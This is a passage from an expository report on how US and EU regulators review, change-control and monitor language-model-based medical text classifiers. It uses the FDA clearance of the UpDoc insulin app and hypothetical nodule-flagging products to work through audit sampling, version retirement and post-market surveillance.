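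Trials are slow, and software changes quickly. Agweyu and colleagues tested a May 2025 release of GPT-4o and published in June 2026, by which time much stronger models were available. They describe their results as a "temporal benchmark" and report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. A trial also measures one product in one workflow, and a hospital that sends flags to a different inbox may get a different result. Delay can also harm patients. *Real-world before-and-after evaluation of AI support for lung cancer diagnosis* reports that 50–60% of people in the US with incidental lung nodules do not receive the follow-up that guidelines recommend.

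The objection about size is convincing for trials that measure survival but much weaker for trials that measure follow-up. Four months is a short wait for a product that will influence thousands of decisions, and a new model version probably affects accuracy more than it affects whether doctors act on a flag. A hospital group could run the trial while introducing the classifier, by switching on the flags at its clinics in random order. A wrong label from the brain-bleed alert can misdirect care within minutes, so the alert should go through silent running and a reader study with planted errors before any patient's doctor sees its output.

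## What authorised language-based products have had to show

Regulators do not always ask for a clinical study, even for software that tells patients how much insulin to take. On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by speaking or typing, and the app tells them their next dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable".

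Part of the UpDoc app works as a text classifier, turning a patient's own words into fixed fields such as a glucose reading or a symptom, although the maker, also called UpDoc, does not sell the app as a classifier. The company says the app uses large language models to communicate with patients, so the clearance is a useful case for examining what evidence a language-based product must provide.

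### How UpDoc arrives at a dose

A clinician sets up the treatment plan in a web portal, choosing the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The clinician also decides how the app responds to high or low readings and particular symptoms. The patient then enters data by keypad, voice or chat, or connects a glucose meter. A component called the Conversation Service handles the spoken and typed exchanges, and the cloud software calculates the dose from the clinician's settings.

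The maker's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, describes several limits. By default, a dose can change by at most 20% at a time. The clinician decides how often it may rise, usually every 3 to 10 days depending on the insulin. It can fall daily, but repeated falls trigger a review by the clinician.

The app records whether a symptom is present but does not try to diagnose it. If the treatment plan covers the symptom, the app may change the dose, or lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan does not cover it, the app always locks, so an unexpected symptom cannot lead to a higher dose, provided the software recognises it as a symptom.

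### An older calculator as the main evidence

UpDoc reached the market through the 510(k) route, by showing equivalence to a device already on sale. Its predicate was Hygieia's d-Nav, which also calculates the next insulin dose for people with type 2 diabetes. Patients using d-Nav enter data on a keypad. UpDoc's maker listed voice and chat entry, symptom reports and extra safety instructions as the key differences, and argued that its tests showed UpDoc to be as safe and effective as d-Nav. The FDA agreed 85 days after receiving the submission, according to the dates in its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

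The maker submitted evidence from software testing under IEC 62304 (the life-cycle standard), cybersecurity testing, and human-factors (usability) studies. The usability studies included clinicians and adults with type 2 diabetes who had varying experience of technology. The FDA concluded that participants could perform all the critical tasks safely, but the public documents do not give the number of participants or errors.

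The FDA did treat the software as risky. It expected documentation for a "major level of concern", the highest level in its 2005 software guidance, because a wrong dose can hurt someone. (The 2023 guidance had replaced that document by then, and the decision summary refers to both.)

UpDoc also faced fewer requirements because of its choice of predicate. The FDA put the app in class II as a drug dose calculator, under a regulation written for calculators of lung function. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a regulatory consultancy, points out that this regulation is sparse and has no detailed list of special controls. The device type that the FDA created for ContaCT, the stroke triage software, has such a list, which includes putting test results in the labelling. UpDoc had no comparable obligation to publish how often its software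 misunderstands a patient.

In its announcement of the clearance, UpDoc (2026) refers to a "landmark clinical trial" that its founders led at Stanford. According to Innolitics, this was a randomised trial of a voice-based system for managing basal insulin, which ran from March 2021 to December 2022. In January 2024 the company was reportedly using several language models, including GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, after the trial had ended. The trial is evidence for adjusting insulin by voice, but it could not have tested how well GPT-4 understands patients.

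### Confining the model to patients' words

The FDA's decision summary for UpDoc mentions neither AI nor a language model, but it requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. A language model would be poorly suited to that part of the product because its answers can vary between runs. The law firm Steptoe concludes that UpDoc obtained FDA authorisation "by keeping the model away from the decisions".

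This design prevents the model from generating a dose itself, and the maker can test the calculation thoroughly because its inputs are numbers and fixed categories. However, even a correct calculation gives a wrong dose if the inputs are wrong. Innolitics argues that the main question becomes whether the model will "extract and route the right facts".

Suppose a clinician's plan raises the insulin dose when the average of the last three fasting readings is above 130 mg/dL. A patient's readings are 126, 128 and 115, which average 123, so the dose should stay the same. If the software transcribes "one fifteen" as "one fifty", the average becomes about 135 and the dose goes up. On a dose of 30 units, the default limit would cap the increase at 6 units. This may prevent a catastrophe, but the patient would still take more insulin than the plan intended.

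Recognising symptoms is closer to ordinary text classification. If a patient says, "I was a bit shaky last night but fine after some juice," the software has to identify a possible episode of low blood sugar, even though the patient describes it as over. Mistaking a harmless remark for a symptom may lock the app and cause an unnecessary call to the clinic. Missing a symptom is worse, because the app may then raise a dose that is already too high. Steptoe's description is slightly generous because, although the model may not choose the dose, its decision about whether "a bit shaky" counts as a symptom can determine which rule applies.

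Human-factors studies can catch some of these errors, especially if patients see and confirm what the software has recorded, but they are usually too small to measure rare ones. If 30 patients each made ten entries by voice without an error, the true error rate could still plausibly be about 1%. At that rate, someone who logged one reading a day could expect three or four wrong entries a year. An accuracy study with thousands of recorded entries, in different accents and with background noise, would give a much better estimate. UpDoc may have done one, but the public summaries leave out most of what a maker submits.

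The same design would suit some of the invented nodule products better than others. In the follow-up assistant, a language model could extract the nodule's size and type from the report, and ordinary code could then look up the options in the Fleischner Society's criteria. The maker could test the code on every combination of size and type, and measure the accuracy of the extraction separately for each field.

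The simple flag is harder to divide in this way. When a report is vaguely worded, deciding whether it "needs follow-up" is the clinical judgement, and the language model would still make it. The brain-bleed alert could follow a fixed rule, such as "notify the doctor if the report describes a new bleed", but nearly all the risk lies in deciding whether the report describes one, so its maker would gain little from pointing out that the rule is deterministic.

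### What UpDoc may change without asking again

The FDA also authorised a predetermined change control plan, under which the maker can make listed changes without a new submission. The decision summary refers to six categories of change but lists five, and the maker's summary also has five:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | How many readings make up an average; which symptoms count as signs of low blood sugar |
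| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins and their dose ranges |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting; sliding scales |
| User interface | Spanish or Mandarin; new layouts and icons |
| Ways to enter data | Apple HealthKit; a new glucose monitor |

A change must pass every automated test before the maker releases it. Readings imported from another source must match manually entered ones exactly, and unit conversions must have an error rate of zero. Clinical experts also review each change, and the maker must tell users about it.

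These criteria suit dosing code well, because each test has one correct answer, but they are less informative about how well software interprets language. If the maker adds "feeling foggy" to the symptoms of low blood sugar, the software also has to recognise the many ways patients describe it. A language model can pass every test in a fixed set and still misinterpret a patient whose wording the tests didn't include.

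New languages raise a similar problem. The plan classes Spanish and Mandarin as interface improvements. It mentions translating the patient instructions and the app's screens, but does not make clear whether patients could also speak to the app in those languages. If they could, the maker would need to test the conversation in each language with real speakers, because good performance in English would not show that the software works in Spanish or Mandarin.

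The published list does not include replacing the language model, so the maker would have to assess that change under the ordinary rules for modified devices, unless the full plan covers it in details that the FDA has not published.

### Whether the FDA has authorised generative AI

UpDoc announced the clearance on 25 June 2026, six months after the FDA's decision, and called the app the first medical device software to use "patient-facing large language models". In September a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. The two statements are hard to reconcile, since large language models are a kind of generative AI.

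On the day of the announcement, Innolitics was not sure whether the announcement referred to the December clearance or to a newer one that the FDA might not yet have published. A newer clearance would contradict the spokesperson just as much. The department may not count a device whose language model only handles conversation, or the version the FDA cleared may not have depended on such a model. The public documents do not settle this, because they do not identify a model, its version or its prompts.

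The announcement is also broader than the clearance. It describes a platform that adjusts medications, facilitates lab orders and coordinates with care teams, and that will let clinicians deploy agents "to complete tasks autonomously on their behalf". The cleared indications cover insulin instructions for type 2 diabetes, based on a plan that a clinician has set. Some of the other functions may not need clearance, but a hospital should still ask which of them the FDA reviewed, rather than take "FDA-cleared platform" to mean that it reviewed them all.

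### Other signs of official approval

In the US, the FDA has given breakthrough designations to several other language-based products that it has not cleared. Two of them, from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, are features that interpret chest X-rays and draft radiology reports. A third, from Modella AI, analyses pathology images together with clinical data. The designation gives a promising device priority in the FDA's review, but the maker still has to prove that the device is safe and effective before selling it.

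The FDA has included an AI voice agent from Limbic, a mental health company, in a pilot called TEMPO. The agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. Companies in the pilot are exempt from the usual authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. Taking part therefore does not show that the voice agent works, and it is not evidence about Limbic Access, the company's separate tool for mental health referrals in the UK.

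A buyer could easily mistake these arrangements for clearance, particularly when reading a press release. The quickest check is to ask for the product's 510(k) or De Novo number and read its indications for use in the FDA's database.

### Looking for text-based devices on the FDA's list

The obvious place to look for authorised text classifiers is the list on the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page. The agency updated the list on 16 June and 4 September 2026, according to *CDRH New* (2026), its log of device announcements. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, counts 1,614 entries in the September version in its guide, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

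Most FDA-authorised AI devices work on images. Radiology accounted for 76% of the AI devices cleared by 2025, and none of the 1,430 authorised up to December 2025 was in psychiatry or behavioural health, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Mental health care depends heavily on conversations and written notes, so its absence suggests that few authorised devices process language. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 1,016 authorisations up to December 2024 that found no evidence of large language models.

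Some authorised devices may still process text despite that finding. They could use keyword rules or older statistical methods, and a product that mainly analyses scans may also process the accompanying report. A product's medical specialty does not show what its software takes as input, because a device in the radiology group might process images, reports or both.

The FDA's list also has gaps because of how the agency compiles it. The agency finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries or classifications, and it warns that the list is not comprehensive. This method could easily miss UpDoc, because its decision summary contains no such terms and it is classified as a dose calculator. Searching the summaries for "language model" or "natural language processing" would miss it too, because the FDA describes the feature only as "voice or text-based interactions".

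A thorough search would mean reading the summaries themselves. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* used GPT-4.1 to extract details of validation from 1,227 summaries, which averaged about 11 pages and totalled nearly 14,000. Researchers could use the same approach to search for devices that take reports, notes or speech as input, and then check the results by hand. They would still miss devices whose makers had not described those inputs.

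In 2025 the FDA said it would explore ways to tag devices that contain large language models and other foundation models, and it encouraged makers to mention these models in their public summaries. A tag for the type of input would be at least as useful for text classifiers. A hospital that wants software to read referral letters needs to know which products the FDA has reviewed for that task, whatever kind of model they use.

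The list also provides little evidence of benefit to patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. The search may have missed some trials, such as those registered before the product had its final name. Even so, UpDoc's lack of a clinical study looks normal for an AI device, rather than an exception made for a language-based one.

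### What the public can read in the US and the EU

The FDA has published four documents on UpDoc: a database entry, the clearance letter, the maker's summary and its own decision summary. Together they cover some of a hospital's questions much better than others.

| Question | Answer in the public documents |
|---|---|
| What may the product be used for? | Insulin instructions for adults with type 2 diabetes, under a clinician's plan |
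| What did the maker compare it with? | d-Nav, feature by feature |
| Did it improve patients' blood sugar? | The maker did no clinical testing for the submission |
| How often does it misread a value or symptom? | No figure |
| Which language model does it use? | No answer |
| What can change without a new submission? | Five categories, with the main tests |

The FDA says its public summaries leave out most of the information in an application. A figure may therefore be missing because the maker never measured it or because nobody published it. The figure for UpDoc's reading errors is missing, and an outsider cannot tell whether the maker measured them.

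In the EU, Article 32 of the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance, including a summary of the clinical evaluation, only for implantable and class III devices. Most text classifiers that inform care are in class IIa or IIb, so they do not need one. The notified body still assesses the clinical evidence for these products, but it does not have to publish its report.

An insulin app like UpDoc would probably be in class IIb or III in the EU, depending on how dangerous the notified body judged a wrong dose to be. The public could read a summary of its clinical evidence if it were in class III, but for a class IIb device they might have to rely on the instructions for use and whatever the maker chose to publish.

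The maker would also find it harder to rely on d-Nav, because the EU's stricter test of equivalence would require similar algorithms and access to Hygieia's data. Without those, the maker would need clinical data on its own product or would have to show convincingly that non-clinical tests alone were enough.

For a text classifier in class IIa or IIb, the EU may therefore require more clinical evidence than the FDA but make less of it public. A hospital can obtain some of the unpublished evidence by requiring the maker, as a condition of purchase, to provide the clinical evaluation and the full accuracy study, including the missed cases, the false alarms and the exact version tested. For a product like UpDoc, it should also ask for the error rate of each field that the language model fills in, because a correct dosing formula can give a wrong dose if the glucose reading is wrong.

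## Updates and monitoring after release

A regulator's decision covers one version of a text classifier. After release, the maker will want to improve it, the supplier of its language model will bring out new versions, and hospitals will change how they write reports. Change control is the procedure a maker follows to test and record each change, and to decide whether it needs outside review first. Post-market surveillance is the search for problems that arise in use, including those caused by unplanned changes.

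### When a change needs a new US submission

The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains the legal test for devices that reached the market through a 510(k) or De Novo request. The maker must submit a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. Improvements count too, so a maker that rewrites its prompt with the intent of catching many more nodules will probably need a new submission.

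For other changes, the maker works through four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity?
2. Does it only return the software to the specification that the FDA last cleared?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that existing safeguards do not control, or require a new safeguard against such harm?
4. Could it significantly affect clinical function or performance?

The maker can usually record the change and release it if the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, but usually needs a new 510(k) if the answer to either of the other two is yes.

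If the maker's risk assessment shows that a change could significantly affect safety, the maker has to make a submission, even if every later test goes well. Surprising test results can also overturn an earlier decision not to submit.

The maker also has to compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, rather than with the previous version. Otherwise, it could edit the prompt five times, lose one percentage point of sensitivity each time, and treat every edit as minor even though sensitivity had fallen from 95% to 90%.

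### When a notified body has to know

In the EU, the rules for reporting a software change depend partly on the maker's contract with its notified body. Under the MDR, a maker that uses the usual route must tell the notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality management system or its range of devices. For class III devices, the maker also needs approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For most class IIa and IIb software, the notified body's own procedures and contracts determine which design changes the maker must report and when it must wait for an answer.

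Under the MDR's rules on device identifiers (the codes that let authorities trace a product), a new or modified algorithm needs a new device identifier, while a minor bug fix or security patch needs only a new version number. Although these rules govern traceability rather than approval, they are a fair guide to which changes a notified body will want to know about.

Neither the MDR nor the 2017 guidance was drafted with prompts in mind, so the answers below are probable ones.

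| Change to the nodule classifier | US | EU, class IIa or IIb |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch with no other effect | Record it | Record it |
| Repair that restores the cleared performance | Record it | Usually record it |
| New version of the supplier's model | New 510(k) likely | Tell the notified body before release |
| Prompt rewritten to reduce misses | New 510(k) likely | Tell the notified body before release |
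| Lower threshold for flagging | New 510(k) likely if performance moves noticeably | Tell the notified body before release |
| New claim to diagnose cancer | New submission | New assessment, perhaps in a higher class |

Changing the classifier's threshold affects how many patients it misses, so editing this one number in a settings file can matter more than adding thousands of lines of code.

### The three parts of a change plan

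If the maker knows in advance what it will want to change, it can submit a predetermined change control plan and ask the FDA to authorise those changes along with the device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain. The FDA dates the current version August 2025.

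The maker describes each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Changes may improve performance, let the device accept new sources of the same kind of input, or adapt it to a subgroup of the patients it already covers, but they must stay within the intended use. The maker also states whether software or people will apply each change, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

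For each listed change, the test protocol describes how the maker will collect and label data, retrain the model, measure performance and release the update. The maker sets the pass marks in advance. If a change fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and leave the change out.

In the impact assessment, the maker compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits against the risks, and explains how the tests control those risks. The maker then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

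The FDA illustrates the limits with a hypothetical alarm for intensive care. The maker has an authorized plan to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin. If retraining achieves this, the maker can release the new version without a new submission. In another scenario, the retrained model can predict a patient's decline before it starts. The plan contains no tests for this ability, so the maker needs a new submission before advertising it.

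Departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, which exposes the maker to seizure of the product or an injunction. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

### A plan for the nodule classifier

Suppose the FDA has cleared the improved nodule classifier, which has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%. A short version of its plan might read:

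| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Listed changes | (A) Move to a later version of the same supplier's model, with any prompt edits it needs. (B) Move the flagging threshold within stated limits. |
| Outside the plan | Other languages, other kinds of scan, another supplier, any claim to diagnose cancer |
| Test data | 440 true cases and 1,760 non-cases, all new, from at least three hospitals that the developers did not use. Two radiologists label them independently. |
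| Pass marks | With 95% confidence, sensitivity is no more than 3 points lower and specificity no more than 1 point lower than in the cleared version and in the current one. |
| Release | Two weeks of silent running, then one hospital, then the rest. Users receive the new accuracy figures. |
| Impact assessment | A may change which reports the classifier misses. B trades misses against false alarms. After A, the old threshold may no longer suit the new model's scores, so the maker must test A and B together. |

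The number of cases follows from the margin. Both versions read the same reports, so only those on which their labels differ affect the comparison. If the versions are equally good, the number of true cases needed for 80% power is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / *m*²

*d* is the share of cases on which the versions disagree, and *m* is the margin. With *d* at 5% and *m* at 3 points, *n* is about 436. A 5-point margin would need 157 cases, but it would allow up to ten additional missed nodules a month, instead of six, in the hospital group. For a 1-point margin on specificity, the formula gives 1,568 non-cases if the versions disagree on 2% of them.

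An update that lowered true sensitivity by one percentage point would still pass about half the time. Several such updates could add up to a large loss, so the plan compares each new version with both the current version and the originally cleared one, as the FDA recommends.

Change A is the weak point of the plan because the FDA wants specific changes, and nobody can describe in detail a model that the supplier has not built yet. The agency also expects the plan to describe retraining practices and training data, which a maker that rents its model does not control. The maker could argue that fixed labels and strict pass marks contain the risk whatever is inside the new model. FDA reviewers may or may not accept that argument, so the maker should ask them before submitting. If they object, the maker can withdraw the plan and the FDA can still authorise the device.

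### When the supplier changes or retires the model

A manufacturer that uses a model on a supplier's servers usually picks either a dated version, which should stay the same until the supplier retires it, or a general name that always points to the latest version. The general name is a poor choice for a medical device because the supplier could replace the model without the manufacturer noticing, and the manufacturer would then be selling a changed device it had not tested.

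A language model's performance can change substantially between versions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, and its accuracy in distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Both versions are long out of date, and the task is very different from work in radiology. But a newer version that is better overall can still do worse with a prompt that the device's maker tuned for the old one.

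Using a dated version of the model only postpones the problem, because the supplier can retire that version. Suppose the supplier gives six months' notice and the maker has no change plan. Collecting enough consecutive reports for an accuracy study like the earlier one takes about five weeks, and labelling them and settling disagreements might take another eight. If the FDA then takes 85 days, as it did for UpDoc, the whole process takes about 25 of the 26 weeks, with no allowance for a failed test. An enriched sample would save time. A change plan that covered the switch would also save time, because the maker could release the new version as soon as it passed testing.

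If the maker runs out of time, it has to withdraw the product or ask the supplier for an extension. A significant change needs clearance before release, even if its purpose is to keep the service going. Hospitals therefore need a way to find neglected nodules without the software, and staff who still know how to use that method.

The FDA also suggests that makers consider how to return a device to its previous version if an update goes wrong. A maker that hosts its own model can keep the old copy, but one that rents a model can go back only while the supplier still runs the old version. A maker that rents should therefore switch to the new version well before the supplier retires the old one.

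The maker can reduce its dependence on the model's supplier through a contract that requires dated versions, a long notice period and no silent changes. Using an open model on its own servers avoids forced retirement, but the maker then has to run the servers and may lose some accuracy. If the maker keeps an old model indefinitely, competitors will move on and raise the state of the art against which a notified body judges the device.

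### What the EU offers in place of a plan

The current MDR has no formal equivalent of the US plan. A maker can describe expected updates in its technical documentation and agree with its notified body how to handle them, but another notified body might not accept the same arrangement. The European Commission acknowledges "diverging practices across the EU" and unpredictable certification timelines.

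The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. For systems that continue to learn after release, it exempts changes that the maker determined in advance and documented for the first assessment. These rules do not yet apply to medical devices, and they would not remove the maker's duties to its notified body under the MDR.

The Commission's reform proposal would change device law to let a maker and its notified body agree on a plan for future changes. This would help the maker of the nodule classifier most when its supplier retires a model. The plan's usefulness will depend largely on how specific notified bodies expect the listed changes to be.

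### Surveillance duties in the EU

Every maker of a medical device in the EU needs a post-market surveillance plan, whatever the device's class. The plan covers how the maker will collect complaints, user feedback, published research and information on similar products. It must also set indicators and threshold values for reassessing whether the benefits outweigh the risks. For the nodule classifier, these could include the share of reports flagged at each hospital and the number of misses found in audits.

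Post-market clinical follow-up is the part of this work that updates the clinical evaluation. It can include studies or data from patient registers, and a manufacturer that omits it must justify doing so. The omission would be hard to justify for the nodule classifier, because its accuracy study provided little evidence about transplant patients or hospitals with unusual report templates. A useful follow-up study would test the product on reports from those patients and hospitals.

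Makers then summarise what they have learned from monitoring. Makers of class I devices write a surveillance report and update it when necessary. Makers of class IIa devices write a periodic safety update report at least every two years, and makers of class IIb and III devices write one at least every year. Because the software's model may change every few months, makers should review the data far more often than this and treat the reports as a record of their monitoring.

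Serious incidents cannot wait for the next report. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, directly or indirectly, to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The maker has to report it immediately once a link to the device is reasonably possible, with these outer limits:

- **2 days** for a serious public health threat;
- **10 days** for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health;
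- **15 days** for other serious incidents.

A missed nodule that turns out to be cancer can fit the MDR's definition of a serious incident, since the harm may be indirect. But the maker might argue that a product with a stated sensitivity of 92% is working as specified when it misses 8% of cases. The MDR's trend reporting rule partly addresses this by requiring the maker to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. To detect such a rise, the maker first has to know how many cases the product misses.

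### Adverse-event reports and ordered studies in the US

In the US, a manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

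The FDA can also order a study under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 522 covers, among others, class II and III devices whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, which could include the brain-bleed alert. For a class III device, the FDA can make a study a condition of approval.

The FDA receives few reports on AI devices. Babic and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) looked at about 820 AI devices and found 943 adverse-event reports from 2010 to 2023. A handful of devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, so most had none. This is probably because staff rarely connect a poor outcome with a wrong label, though the software may instead be very safe. The reporting system works better for visible failures, such as a pump stopping, than for omissions, such as software not raising a flag.

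Lee and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Health Forum*, found that 60 of 950 authorised AI devices had been involved in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls occurred within a year of authorisation, and the most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error. Most of these devices process images or signals, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a text classifier would fail.

### Sixteen misses among 9,522 reports

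Clinicians see the nodule classifier's false alarms every day but not its misses. The patient does not know that the software overlooked anything, and any cancer may take months or years to cause symptoms.

A random audit of the unflagged reports finds few of these misses. In the original example, 16 of the month's 9,522 unflagged reports are misses, so the expected number in a sample of 500 is:

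500 × 16 / 9,522 = 0.84

The audit has a 42% chance of finding none of the 16 cases the classifier missed. If the classifier deteriorated and missed 32 cases, its sensitivity would fall from 92% to 84%, and the audit would still have an 18% chance of finding none of them.

Even if an audit finds no misses, auditors can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.6% of unflagged reports are misses. There could still be 57 misses a month, which would mean a sensitivity of about 76%. To find ten misses on average, auditors would have to read nearly 6,000 reports, which would take about 100 hours every month at a minute per report.

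### Sampling near the threshold

The auditors can find more misses by looking where misses are likely. Suppose the classifier gives each report a score, and the tenth of unflagged reports with the highest scores (952 of them) contains 12 of the 16 misses. The auditors read 400 reports from this group and 100 from the remaining 8,570:

| Group | Reports | Misses | Audited | Expected misses found |
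|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 952 | 12 | 400 | 5.04 |
| All other unflagged reports | 8,570 | 4 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Total | 9,522 | 16 | 500 | 5.09 |

The auditors find six times as many misses for the same amount of reading, but they have to weight the results to estimate the monthly total. Each miss in the first group counts as about 2.4, because they read 400 of its 952 reports, while each miss in the second group counts as about 86. A single unlucky find in the second group would make the classifier look far worse than it is, so the maker should combine several months of results before drawing conclusions.

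This method fails if the classifier is wrong with high confidence, for example about a new template that it misreads every time. The random sample from the second group gives some protection. The auditors can also select unflagged reports that contain words such as "nodule" or "repeat CT", or that a different model would flag. If the classifier returns only yes or no instead of a score, the maker can use reports whose label changed between runs, as in the repeatability tests.

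### Linking reports to later diagnoses

Hospitals can also check the earlier reports of patients later diagnosed with lung cancer for descriptions of nodules that the classifier did not flag. This finds the misses that matter most without requiring anyone to read thousands of normal reports.

The classifier misses 192 cases a year. If 3.6% of these patients had lung cancer within a year, as in the Danish study, the hospitals would find about seven cancers. Doctors would probably have followed up about three-quarters of the missed nodules without the software, so only about two of the seven patients would have had a delayed diagnosis. A maker that relied on complaints might therefore hear of only two of the 192 missed cases each year, or none.

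Later scans give an earlier and larger signal of missed findings. When a radiologist writes that a nodule was "already visible in March", the hospital can check whether the March report described it and whether the classifier flagged it. If the report did not mention the nodule, the radiologist missed it rather than the classifier.

The hospital holds all these records, and the maker usually does not. Surveillance may therefore depend as much on a contract that gives the maker audit results, or lets it analyse records inside the hospital's systems, as on any statistical method.

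### Watching the flag rate and the text

The number of reports flagged each month is the easiest warning sign to monitor because it requires no labels. The classifier normally flags 478 of 10,000 reports a month, and chance alone gives that count a standard deviation of about 21. A count below 414 or above 542, more than three standard deviations from normal, deserves investigation.

Monitoring the number of flagged reports detects a loss of specificity much better than a loss of sensitivity, because true cases are such a small share of all reports. If specificity fell from 97% to 96%, the classifier would flag about 576 reports, enough to trigger the alarm. If sensitivity fell from 92% to 80%, the count would drop only from 478 to 454, which is within the normal monthly range. Sensitivity would have to fall to about 60% before the average count left that range.

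A problem at one hospital can also go unnoticed in the group's total. Suppose the group has ten hospitals of equal size, and one adopts a template that stops the classifier from flagging anything there. The group's count falls from 478 to about 430, which is still within the normal range. A separate chart for that hospital would show the problem within a month, because its count would fall from 48 to zero, below its normal range of 28 to 68.

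Flag rates can change quickly when the mix of patients changes. Wong and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's sepsis model at 24 US hospitals as COVID-19 arrived. Alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%. The rise was a reason to check the model, but it didn't prove that the model had failed, since the remaining patients were sicker and some of the extra alerts may have been right. The model used structured data rather than notes.

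The maker can also monitor the text of the reports, including their length, the share that mention a nodule, and any new headings or languages. A sudden change may mean that the hospital has bought a new dictation system or hired an outside reporting company. It is an early sign that the old accuracy figures may no longer apply, even if no one yet knows whether accuracy has changed.

The maker can detect a supplier's unannounced changes by running the same few hundred stored reports every day and comparing the labels with earlier ones. Because the reports stay the same, if more labels change than the repeatability tests predict, the cause must be the model, the prompt or the surrounding software. The maker should keep these reports out of its accuracy studies.

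### The FDA's request for comment and what followed

The FDA has not told makers which of these methods to use. On 30 September 2025 it asked the public how to measure AI devices after release. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes the request as seeking practical ways to detect, assess and mitigate changes in performance. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that makers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how a device will behave as patients, clinical practice and data change.

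The FDA's questions covered performance measures, monitoring tools, data sources, triggers for closer evaluation, user behaviour, and obstacles such as privacy. The agency was most interested in methods already in large-scale clinical use. It also asked how respondents define a decline in performance, which suggests that it had no settled definition. Comments closed on 1 December 2025, and the agency stressed that the request did not propose any policy.

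The FDA addressed monitoring again in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, which describes several ways to match the amount of monitoring to a device's risk. That approach would suit the invented products, since the brain-bleed alert might need weekly checks against confirmed diagnoses, while a quarterly audit could be enough for the follow-up assistant. For now, makers have to design their own monitoring and persuade reviewers that it is adequate.

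The FDA is also paying for a national system, to be built by the patient-safety organisation ECRI, that will track how AI performs in US hospitals (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*). ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so results are not expected soon. Yesil describes the project as infrastructure rather than enforcement.

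A monitoring system shared by hospitals could reveal problems that no single hospital can identify alone, such as a model update that lowers flag rates everywhere in the same week. It will find missed nodules only if the hospitals also supply later diagnoses or audited labels. Harvey (2026) warns in *Sharp focus* that a decline in a model's performance at a new hospital can go unnoticed for months, and that monitoring duties will help patients only if someone enforces and funds them. For a text classifier, much of that funding would have to pay radiologists to read reports that the software did not flag.

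## Text classification used without pre-market review

A text classifier can influence care even if no one outside the organisation that supplies or uses it has examined the evidence. US law exempts some decision-support software from device rules, and EU law lets hospitals make devices for their own use. Clinicians also paste notes into general-purpose chatbots, and suppliers add clinical flags to software that hospitals bought for billing or note-taking.

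### Exempt decision support in the US

The maker of the follow-up assistant decides for itself whether its product meets the four conditions for exemption. If it does, the maker doesn't have to show the FDA its validation results. The agency recommends that the maker describe its data and results to clinicians, but no regulator checks that description before sale. A maker could therefore advertise a sensitivity inflated by testing on clearly worded reports, and a clinician could discover this only if the maker disclosed how it chose the reports.

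The exemption does not cover software that meets the legal criteria for class III, as the FDA notes in its guidance. A stricter reading of the condition on independent review would also exclude many language models. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that these models fail the condition because the real basis of an answer is a set of word probabilities that no clinician can inspect. The model's explanation is just more output, and even a genuine citation may not support the claim. The argument is convincing for a bare label such as "urgent", but less so for the follow-up assistant, which shows the clinician its source sentence and the published criteria.

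Congress requires a public report on exempt software every two years. The FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) drew on interviews, published research, adverse-event reports and public comments, and found more benefits than risks. But makers of exempt software do not have to report injuries to the FDA, so the agency would probably not hear of many failures.

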